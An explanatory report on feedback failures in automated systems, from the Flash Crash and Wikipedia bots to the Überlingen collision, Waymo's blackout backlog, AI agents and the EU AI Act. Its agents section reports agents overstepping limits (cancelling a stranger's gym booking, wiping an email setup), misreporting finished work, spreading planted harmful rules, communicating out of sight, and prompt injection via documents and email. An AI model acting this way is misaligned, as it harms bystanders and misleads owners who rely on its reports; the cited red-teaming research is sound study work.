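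The role of the high-frequency traders is also in dispute. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of every E-Mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way when the market fell as they had before, while slower market makers changed their behavior. All the intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 until longer-term buyers arrived.

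This finding supports the official account of the feedback but doesn't independently confirm it, because the investigators had based part of that account on an early version of the same paper. Kirilenko and colleagues also describe rival work. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, which would mean it sold less aggressively than the official account implies. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the fund's orders were of that kind. They also suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-Minis and of a separate fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found that signs of abnormal trading appeared hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile when the sale began.

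Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash.

These explanations are mostly compatible. A fragile market, a large sale with no price limit and intermediaries with little room to hold contracts could each have made the others more dangerous. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". The order of events is well established, but nobody can test how far the market would have fallen without the fund's program.

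### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Two systems can also react to each other for years without the effect growing. Wikipedia has many bots, programs that make routine edits such as mending links or removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits 3 times. Bots were also more likely than people to undo each other's edits in turn, often about a month apart, and some pairs kept this up for years. The paper concluded that even simple bots designed to be helpful could conflict for long periods, partly because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

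Bots make far more edits than humans, which makes the comparison between them less striking. As Tsvetkova and colleagues point out, bots undid someone else's work in a smaller share of their edits than humans did. Most of the apparent disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia began moving those links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers thought the move had probably ended the conflict.

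Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether most of the apparent conflict between bots was conflict at all. One of their examples is a page that only redirects readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect to match. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This appears in the data as DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's edit, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and human editors had made both changes to the title.

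Keeping redirects and language links up to date in this way accounted for 95.8% of the cases in which one bot undid another's edit to an article. Across seven language editions, the bot whose edit was undone made no edit in return in 93.9% of all such cases. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the cases were real conflict, with a best estimate of about 0.5%.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the edits mainly by the short descriptions that bots attach to them, which can be wrong. One faulty bot described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. Both researchers were longtime Wikipedia contributors and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which helped them interpret the edits but may have made them more sympathetic to the bots. However, they checked samples of the actual changes, published their code and data, and explained the routine edits specifically enough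 for others to check the explanation. Their reanalysis therefore seems more convincing than the original claim.

Real conflicts were rare, but in some of them both programs were working correctly. Mathbot added mathematicians to an index every day, using links that included each name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, until somebody told the developer, who fixed it.

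In a third case, Wikipedia's editors had agreed to rename a category of video games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to remove an old instruction to move articles the other way. RussBot followed the old instruction and moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching his bot closely and soon found the cause.

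### When feedback settles and when it grows

Eisen noted that the booksellers' prices rose because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25% instead of 0.17%, each round would have multiplied the price by 0.75 × 1.270589, or about 0.95, and both prices would have gradually fallen.

The same test applies to many other loops. Suppose something pushes a pair of systems away from their normal state by an amount *d*. The first system reacts with a change of *a* × *d*, and the second reacts to that change with one *b* times as large, so the disturbance is *ab* × *d* after one round and (*ab*)ⁿ × *d* after *n* rounds. The disturbance dies away if *ab* is between −1 and 1, and grows if *ab* is greater than 1 or less than −1. If *ab* is negative, the systems overshoot and the disturbance changes direction every round. At exactly −1, they swing back and forth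 indefinitely, much as Mathbot and FrescoBot did with their links.

Delay can make the errors in a feedback loop grow instead of shrink. Suppose a program adds or removes servers to match demand, but always overcorrects by 20%. If it is 100 servers short, it adds 120. It then has 20 too many, removes 24, and is 4 short, so after a few rounds the error is negligible. If the same program's count is always one round old, it does nothing in the first round, because the old count shows no shortage. In the second round it adds 120 servers, which leaves it with 20 too many. In the third it is still using the count from before those servers arrived, so it adds another 120 and has 140 too many. The swings keep growing, to about 190 too few and then 255 too many.

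Automated systems can also react more or less strongly to one another depending on conditions. When many buyers are waiting, a large sale barely moves the price of an E-Mini futures contract, and few other programs react. As buyers leave, a sale of the same size moves the price further and sets off more selling, so a feedback loop that would have died out with more buyers may grow.

A system that recovers from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one. In the lease manager example, 500 expired leases take five minutes to clear, but 5,000 never clear. An engineer who had tested it with 500 would have seen it recover quickly every time.

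## What happens when human and automated responses collide?

Engineers ended the AWS outage partly by switching off automation that was making it worse. Human intervention doesn't always help, though. A person's command may contradict the machine's, and a company that relies on staff to rescue its machines may have too few when many stop at once.

### Two orders for one aircraft

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32 Coordinated Universal Time, killing all 71 people on board.

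Both aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals and calculates every second how soon each one will reach its closest point. At that height it gives a "traffic" warning when about 48 seconds remain and a command to climb or descend when about 35 remain. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their commands, so if one crew has to climb, the other has to descend. TCAS doesn't steer, so the pilots have to carry out the command themselves.

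*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings. The times below come from the report and its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic warning | TCAS gives a traffic warning |
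| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 38–36 | The crew starts to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 34 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb command; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | The pilot flying pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
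| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The pilot flying pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, and the copilot points this out too | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller gave his order at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so he was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians' work on the computer system had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and they had switched off the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system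 but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller was also busy with a delayed Airbus and a faulty backup telephone.

BFU concluded that the controller's late order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS's first commands. As a rough check, suppose each crew took five seconds to react, then one climbed and the other descended at the required 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining half minute each aircraft would have moved about 750 feet, leaving them some 1,500 feet apart.

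The controller's plan required the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet, but he had no display of TCAS commands. TCAS had no data about his order, and its commands worked only if both crews followed them. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the TCAS command. But both pilots spoke at once, which garbled the start of the message, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest. The controller had already seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

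The Tupolev's pilot in command understandably followed the controller instead of TCAS. Controllers' instructions are normally binding, and this one sounded urgent and mentioned the other aircraft. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its commands. International guidance left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". The crew's TCAS course had included no simulator practice, and the pilot in command may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command.

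### Why TCAS should come first

The two crews that collided at Überlingen both acted according to a rule that many people would probably prefer, in which pilots obey the controller if he has given an order and follow TCAS if he hasn't. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's order to descend. The Boeing's crew had no order from him, so they followed the TCAS command, which was also to descend. A controller can speak to only one crew at a time, whereas TCAS gives both crews coordinated commands almost simultaneously.

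In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow TCAS commands whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a command. A crew that stays level despite a command gives up its own half of the separation, but a crew that goes the opposite way can also cancel out the other crew's half. BFU accepted that pilots have final responsibility for their aircraft, but argued that in the seconds they have to respond, they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

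Russia disagreed with parts of the report, and BFU published its objections. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow TCAS because they had already descended to 35,500 feet and the controller had told them about traffic above them. He had also told them the traffic was on their right when it was on their left. These points may explain why the crew kept descending. But the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet when TCAS first commanded a climb, and the controller told the crew about the traffic about 16 seconds later.

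Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev to descend. To do so, they would have had to disobey TCAS and rely on the other crew continuing to disobey it too. If the Tupolev's crew had then started obeying TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing.

Crews may not always follow a rule, so the software also needs a way to respond when they don't. TCAS could already reverse its commands during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would make pilots trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. TCAS probably didn't reverse its commands because the Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same height.

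Engineers had developed a change to this logic, called CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that with the change, TCAS would have reversed its commands, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed their new command. BFU also recommended work on sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not have to rely on a radio call from a busy crew.

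### When a whole fleet needs help

Three aircraft were enough to overload the Zurich controller, whose equipment was degraded. A robotaxi company can receive hundreds of requests from its cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks remote assistance staff, who advise the car without driving it, for confirmation, and the car waits for an answer.

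In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo says it had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped fairly well at first and that the trouble grew as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo had not stopped the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

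SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes and told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars probably stopped more than once. There was about one such stop for every four or five signals crossed, although Waymo hasn't published how many of the stops were at signals.

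In January a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. SFCTA counts at least three. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Workers, mostly Waymo's roadside staff or tow-truck drivers, had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two of those cars.

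### How a queue gets out of hand

A small change in how often cars request help can turn a short wait into a long one. Waymo hasn't published figures for its queue, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout and each meets a dark signal every three minutes, which makes about 267 encounters a minute. Ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can handle 20 requests a minute.

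The staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars request confirmation at 5% of the signals, about 13 requests arrive each minute and the staff keep up easily. At 10%, about 27 arrive, so the queue grows by nearly seven a minute and reaches about 200 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue then waits ten minutes.

This calculation ignores the fact that a waiting car doesn't reach any more signals, so it sends no new requests. Let *W* be the number of cars waiting and *p* the share of signals at which cars send a request. Requests then arrive at a rate of

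(800 − *W*) × *p* / 3 per minute.

With *p* at 10%, this falls to 20 a minute when *W* is 200. So the queue grows more slowly than in the simple version, reaching about 126 cars after half an hour and levelling off at 200.

| Share of signals with a request | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting in the end | Wait for each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | Hardly any | Under a minute |
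| 10% | 27 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 53 | 500 | 25 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because so many cars are already standing in the road: a quarter of the fleet at 10%, and well over half at 20%. This version still leaves out the cars stuck behind the waiting ones, and it assumes that staff work as fast as usual. If each request took 45 seconds, perhaps because the scenes were unfamiliar, ten people could handle only about 13 requests a minute, and even 5% would take up all their time.

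### Why the staff ran short

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. SFCTA's summary of the same hearing lists this ratio among the details that Waymo declined to disclose, so the figure is uncertain. Having few operators for many cars isn't careless if the cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons.

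Suppose each of the 800 cars in the example needs help 0.5% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked lorry or a fallen branch. On average four cars need help at once, and more than ten do so only about 0.3% of the time, so ten staff are nearly always enough. If the fleet grows to 8,000 cars, an average of 40 need help at once, but just under 60 staff, rather than 100, can provide the same level of service. As the fleet grows, the company needs fewer staff per car because one car's trouble more often coincides with another's smooth trip.

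All of this depends on the cars' problems being independent. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same hour, so too few cars are trouble-free to balance the ones that need help. The fleet that grew tenfold would then have ten times as many cars needing help but only about six times the staff. Years of ordinary operation might not reveal the shortage, because staff would answer quickly almost every day.

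A single cause can also disable more than one layer of backup. When the remote staff fell behind, emergency workers phoned Waymo's hotline, but Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the same surge had delayed answers there. Tow trucks would have had to get through streets that the blackout had already jammed. Similarly, in Zurich, one night's technical work removed both the controller's visual warning and the telephone line a colleague could have used to warn him.

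### Fewer requests or better answers?

Waymo's main remedy is a software update that gives its cars information about power outages so they can cross dark signals "more decisively". In the queue example, halving the share of signals with a request has the same effect as doubling the staff, and the update works across the whole fleet at once. But it also removes some human checks in the conditions Waymo introduced them for. The 7,000 crossings are somewhat reassuring, but Waymo hasn't published how many of them a person had confirmed.

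The update also addresses only one shared cause. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called conditions like these unusual "but still foreseeable" and noted that a wireless network failure would leave cars unable to receive remote help. He argued that companies and local officials need to plan together for overwhelmed staff, lost communications and blocked roads. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

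Smith also suspected, though he called it speculation, that poor handling of the queue might have worsened the delays caused by the staff shortage. Some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff first clear a car stuck behind another, it still can't move, and their effort is wasted. Staff need to see the stopped cars as one traffic jam to know which to free first, but a system that treats each car separately won't show them this.

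Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising operational problems, trained its hotline staff further and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many extra staff this involved. These changes should help in emergencies other than blackouts. Jain said that Waymo analysed the demand for remote assistance in detail and could increase the supply to match. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

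A California law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. A company could meet that limit on almost every call in a normal month and still miss it in a blackout, so regulators would need to test the line with many callers at once.

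## Do AI agents fail in the same ways?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to operate tools and take actions over many steps. It might read a customer's email, look up the order and issue a refund. Agents fail in most of the ways that older automation does. They act on a wrong picture of the situation, receive requests nobody planned for, and react to one another. But people and other machines can cause these failures in more ways, because an agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can often reach many services.

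### Any text can become a command

An engineer could list the two meanings of the knob on the A320's autopilot, but nobody can list everything a person might type to an agent. When a request is new to an agent, it often looks for some way to carry the request out, whereas older software would return an error.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He hadn't asked for this and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but it couldn't restore the reservation. The gym's normal booking screen didn't let customers cancel other people's places, so the missing check had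 probably mattered little until an agent bypassed the screen.

Agents also have trouble telling instructions from information. A note stuck to the wall beside a thermostat has no effect on it, but a language model receives its owner's instructions, an incoming email and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text. Nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are commands. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural feature of such systems, not a fixable bug. Attackers exploit it by hiding commands in documents, but it could also cause accidents. An agent summarising a forwarded email might find the words "please cancel the booking", which the sender meant for somebody else, and cancel it.

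An AI agent may have only a display name and a tone of voice to judge whether someone has the authority to give it instructions, and anyone can copy both. A driverless car has a similar problem when someone waves it through a junction, but it can at least check for a police uniform.

Other machines affect an agent through the same text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents take in data from many sources with little supervision and can act on it directly. Those actions change files, databases and websites, which then influence what the agent does next. A filter that can block a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

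An agent can even lose an instruction without anyone interfering. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the agent's software condenses it, and the summary may leave out a rule such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions despite their users' explicit limits. The user, much like a pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode, thinks a rule is still in force after the software has dropped it.

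### Two weeks with live agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands through a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, and change any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

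Each agent had an owner, who set it up and was responsible for it, but other researchers could also write to it. In the terms used for older systems, the owner was the operator and the other researchers were bystanders. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, most of which began with a request from someone other than the owner.

In one of them, a researcher asked a colleague's agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It suggested partial solutions, but she kept pressing, and it eventually said it could reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm, and Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine.

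Ash then reported that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had affected only Ash's computer. Ash could no longer use its email until the owner reinstalled the software by hand.

Ash followed a standard safeguard by asking for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted, not the owner who would lose the account. It also had no feedback from the provider's server, so its record of the situation was wrong in the same way as the braking software's on the wet runway. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Such a report can mislead the owner, who may have no reason to check.

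The next day Ash posted its own account of the incident on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent there put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

### What agents pass on to one another

A more serious case of spreading began when a researcher deliberately manipulated Ash, first persuading it to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord channel. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules, including one that created a special day on which Ash should try to get other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email for that purpose.

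Ash also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained what the rules were for, though neither the researcher who planted the rules nor the constitution had told it to. An honest mistake in a shared document could spread the same way, without an attacker. The account of this case doesn't describe Jarvis acting on the rules, so it is evidence that unsafe instructions can spread between agents, but not that another agent will follow them.

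Caution can spread through the same channels. In another case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied that it would stop accepting such requests. But agreement between agents isn't always a useful check. When someone claimed by email that their owner's Discord account had been stolen, Doug and Mira both asked that same account whether this was true, although a thief using it would also have said no.

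Agents can also get stuck replying to each other. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and charge for a model's work. The exchange didn't grow with each round as the booksellers' prices did, but neither agent had a rule for ending it.

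*Agents of Chaos* was an exploratory study and gives no failure rates. It was meant to find out whether these failures could happen, and one example is enough to show that. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. For instance, several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Without a count of all the attempts, nobody can work out how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. The software was also at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often didn't run.

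### Observed failures and imagined ones

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and identifies seven contributing factors. Broadly, agents miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but their actions interfere with each other, as happened with two Wikipedia bots over the form of a link. They conflict when their goals clash, and they collude when they cooperate in ways people don't want. Li and colleagues add two risks that fit less neatly into these groups. One agent's error may cascade through others, and agents may pass on information that should have stayed in one place.

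People have observed some of these failures in agents, but have only described others in scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses two scenarios to look for harms that could affect a large part of society. The first is set in a smart grid, an electricity network that software helps to balance. Trading agents there might all move the same way and make prices unstable, keep prices high without any explicit agreement, produce chaotic swings, or develop their own ways of communicating. In the second, set in social welfare, interacting agents might end up giving people an unofficial social score.

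Agents that all act the same way could strain a power grid. Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that charges a 5-kilowatt battery when electricity is cheap. The price drops at 2 a.m. and every agent starts charging, which adds 500 megawatts of demand, about as much as a large power station can supply. The price then jumps and they all stop. Each agent has saved its household money, but the grid has had to handle two sudden changes in demand. If the second change trips a power station's safety switch, other stations have to replace the lost supply, and the failure can spread.

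Nobody has observed the smart-grid or welfare scenarios, and Darius and colleagues present them as a way to identify risks, not as forecasts. The scenarios are not equally speculative, though. Older trading programs have already amplified one another's sales, so similar behavior among energy-trading agents would not be very surprising. Unplanned communication also has a precedent. Lu and Bengio describe an OpenAI test incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which agents meant to work independently communicated through a shared service. There is much less evidence for the unofficial social score.

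### Does safety carry over from one agent to several?

Developers mostly test a model's safety on a single agent dealing with a single user. These tests may not show whether a team of agents is safe, because agents that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs a pair of agents, one of which never runs any program while the other, left alone, always halts harmlessly. When the two can exchange messages, they can end up running a dangerous program. Similarly, the telephone features passed their own tests but failed together. The pair of agents was constructed to prove that this is possible, so it doesn't show that safe agents usually become unsafe when combined.

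In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

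Nobody could meet both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating *n* patients cost

4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*).

A total budget of $100,000 covers treatment for at most 14 patients, so the program can catch at most half of the sepsis cases, even if it never treats anyone by mistake. Catching 95% of them requires treating at least 27 patients, at a cost of $144,500. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

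The team's manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested a team on only one of these tasks could therefore have badly misjudged how it would perform on the other.

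Agents in the sepsis team tended to stay within their own modules. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to about 4 points. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only about 16% of the gap. The explanation is also less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but could only observe the behaviors.

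Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, but a combination of two other changes did. The manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any module. This brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and to within a few points of it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

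This remedy suggests that much of the problem came from how the researchers organised the team. A human software company would also struggle if its programmers couldn't talk to each other and nobody was assigned to test the finished product. The experiment is good evidence that safety doesn't automatically carry over to teams of agents, but it doesn't show that teams are bound to be less safe.

An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap across 12 tasks, including ten in which agents wrote proposals for business clients. When some agents in a team refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals explained only part of the gap. On a seven-point ethics scale, Opus 4.1 working alone scored 2.9 points higher than the team, and still 2.3 points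 higher when the researchers left out every refusal. Shen and colleagues don't claim that all models behave this way. Their study also isn't independent support for *Aligning AI Teams*, because everyone who wrote that paper had worked on the earlier one too, and both studies relied mainly on Anthropic's models.

Evidence from other companies' models is more mixed. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests. Each model ran first as a single agent, then as an agent that could delegate the work to a second agent running on the same model. The table shows the number of requests carried out in full, calculated from the paper's percentages.

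| Model | One agent | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

Four models did worse with delegation and two did better, though Gemini's and Kimi's results changed by only two requests each. The delegating agents' instructions also put them under pressure to perform, for example with a deadline, so delegation alone may not explain why four models did worse.

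Claude's result shows how a second agent could make a system safer. If two agents each independently carried out a fifth of harmful requests, both would carry out the same request only 4% of the time. That is about two requests in 49, which is what Ying and colleagues found for Claude. By the same reasoning, the number of harmful requests DeepSeek carried out should have fallen from 15 to about five with a second agent. It rose to 38, so DeepSeek's two agents were clearly not acting as independent checks on each other.

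## What are designers expected to foresee?

No designer can list everything that people and other machines might do to an autonomous system, so most laws and engineering standards require designers to plan only for what is "reasonably foreseeable". People disagree about how much that phrase covers.

Suppose a supermarket delivers groceries with small wheeled robots. The manufacturer programmed them to stop whenever someone stands within a metre and to wait until the person leaves. Most afternoons, a teenager steps in front of a robot for fun. One day he does it where the route crosses a cycle lane, and the robot stands in the lane for four minutes. A cyclist swerves around it, falls and breaks her wrist. The robot did what its specification required. Should the manufacturer have planned for someone doing this?

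### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and supply them under their own names. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that a provider could reasonably expect, given how people behave or the system's "interaction with other systems". Those other systems don't have to use AI. A provider therefore can't dismiss a problem just because another company's machine triggered it.

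However, the definition covers only "use", and the teenager isn't using the robot in any ordinary sense. The supermarket is using it, as the manufacturer intended. An employee who overloads the robot or sends it down a main road would be a clearer case of misuse.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use, and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any others discovered once the system is in service. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage that isn't binding by itself, includes risks from the system's interaction with its environment. A teenager who blocks a robot on an ordinary delivery is part of that environment, so his behavior would count as a risk of intended use if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it.

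It may matter which category he falls into, because the drafting is unclear. The clause that requires providers to adopt safety measures refers only to the risks of intended use. But a later paragraph requires them to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, and Recital 65 also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse. The broader reading seems more natural, but a provider could argue for the narrower one.

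Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must try design first, then protective measures, then information and training for the organisation that uses the system. In this case, the robot could leave the cycle lane before it waits. If that were impossible, it could alert a remote operator. The manufacturer could also advise the supermarket to avoid that crossing when school ends.

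The European Commission's *Article 15* separately requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. It doesn't mention foreseeability in this requirement, so the requirement may cover more than Article 9 does. But it isn't clear that a person standing still counts as an error, a fault or an inconsistency. A different paragraph covers deliberate attacks.

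### When the duties apply, and to which machines

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

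Articles 9 and 15 won't directly cover many of the machines that move among people. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a list of products that EU lawmakers regulate mainly through separate safety laws, and cars and aircraft were already on it. If the delivery robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer will have to follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add requirements reflecting the AI Act's to that regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

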